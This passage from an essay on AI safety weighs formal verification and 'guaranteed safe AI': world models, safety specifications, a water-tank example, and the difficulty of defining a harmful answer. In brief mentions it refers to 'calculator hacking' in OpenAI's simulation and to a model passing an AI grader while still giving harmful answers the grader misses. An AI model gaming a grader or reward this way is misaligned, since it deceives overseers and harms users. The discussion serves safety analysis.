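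The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish what an abstract program does, but only experience can show that a physical computer behaves as the abstract description requires. Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter that nobody had claimed otherwise, since people who verify programs know that they rely on assumptions about the machine. If so, both sides agreed that the proofs depend on these assumptions, and the practical question is how often the assumptions fail.

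CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and part of it has been proved correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested it and other compilers with random programs in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers but found no wrong translations in CompCert's verified part. They did find faults in an unverified part, and others that arose because the mathematical model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. So the proof had removed a kind of error that was common in other compilers, and random testing then found a mistake in the proof's assumptions, as Fetzer's argument would lead us to expect.

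### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that some AI systems should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Above a certain level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's safety. The approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model.

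Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a tank 100 cm deep. In the world model, the water rises by at most 2 cm a minute while the valve is open and doesn't rise while it is closed. A small safety program checks the level every minute and shuts the valve if the water has reached 90 cm. If the water is just below 90 cm at one check, it is still below 92 cm at the next, when the program shuts the valve. The tank therefore never overflows, whatever the AI system does, and nobody has to analyse the neural network to prove it. But if the sensor sticks or rain gets in, the world model is wrong and the tank may overflow.

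World models can include probabilities, so a developer might prove that the chance of an overflow is below one in a million a year. That figure would hold only within the model. Someone would still have to measure how often sensors stick, probably from a sample.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has world models precise enough for proofs about the most serious threats. For example, an engineer could prove that a machine that makes DNA never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens. But proving that it never makes any dangerous sequence would require a model that predicts what any sequence would do in a human body.

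Supporters can reply that a proof's assumptions are at least explicit, so a critic can point to the one that looks false. An auditor who applies last month's failure rate to next month also makes an assumption about the world, often without stating it. Rare failures matter more when capable attackers look for them, which is another reason to prefer a proof to a sample.

These replies are convincing for tanks, databases and lists of pathogens, but weaker for an AI system that talks to millions of people. Even OpenAI's simulation of its own ChatGPT software badly underestimated calculator hacking, and a model of how people will use advice would be much harder to get right.

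### Specifying a harmful answer

Even with a perfect world model, a developer would need a specification of "harmful answer", and there is no agreed one. For example, a nurse or a worried parent may ask how many tablets of a painkiller are dangerous in order to protect a patient or a child, while someone else may want the answer for self-harm. All three can type the same words, so no rule that looks only at the text can separate them. Doctors, lawyers and companies also disagree about what a model should say when it can't tell who is asking.

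A developer could avoid defining "harmful answer" by using an AI grader as the specification. The theorem would then be that the model never gives an answer the grader flags. But the model could satisfy this theorem and still give harmful answers that the grader misses.

Specifications are a bottleneck in ordinary software too. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* (New York Times) that someone must define how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude translate a program into Lean and got 16 proposed fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a proof that the program is correct. A proof about the Lean version applies to the original only if the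 two match. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries don't depend on such a match because they are about the compiled programs themselves.

One line of the specification can determine whether trying to prove the shop agents' lookup tool correct reveals its fault. If the specification is "return a customer whose name and zip code match the request", an engineer could prove that the faulty tool meets it, because the wrong customer's name and zip code do match. If it is "return only the record of the customer making the request", the proof can't succeed, since two customers may share both details, and the engineer would discover the fault while trying to write the proof.
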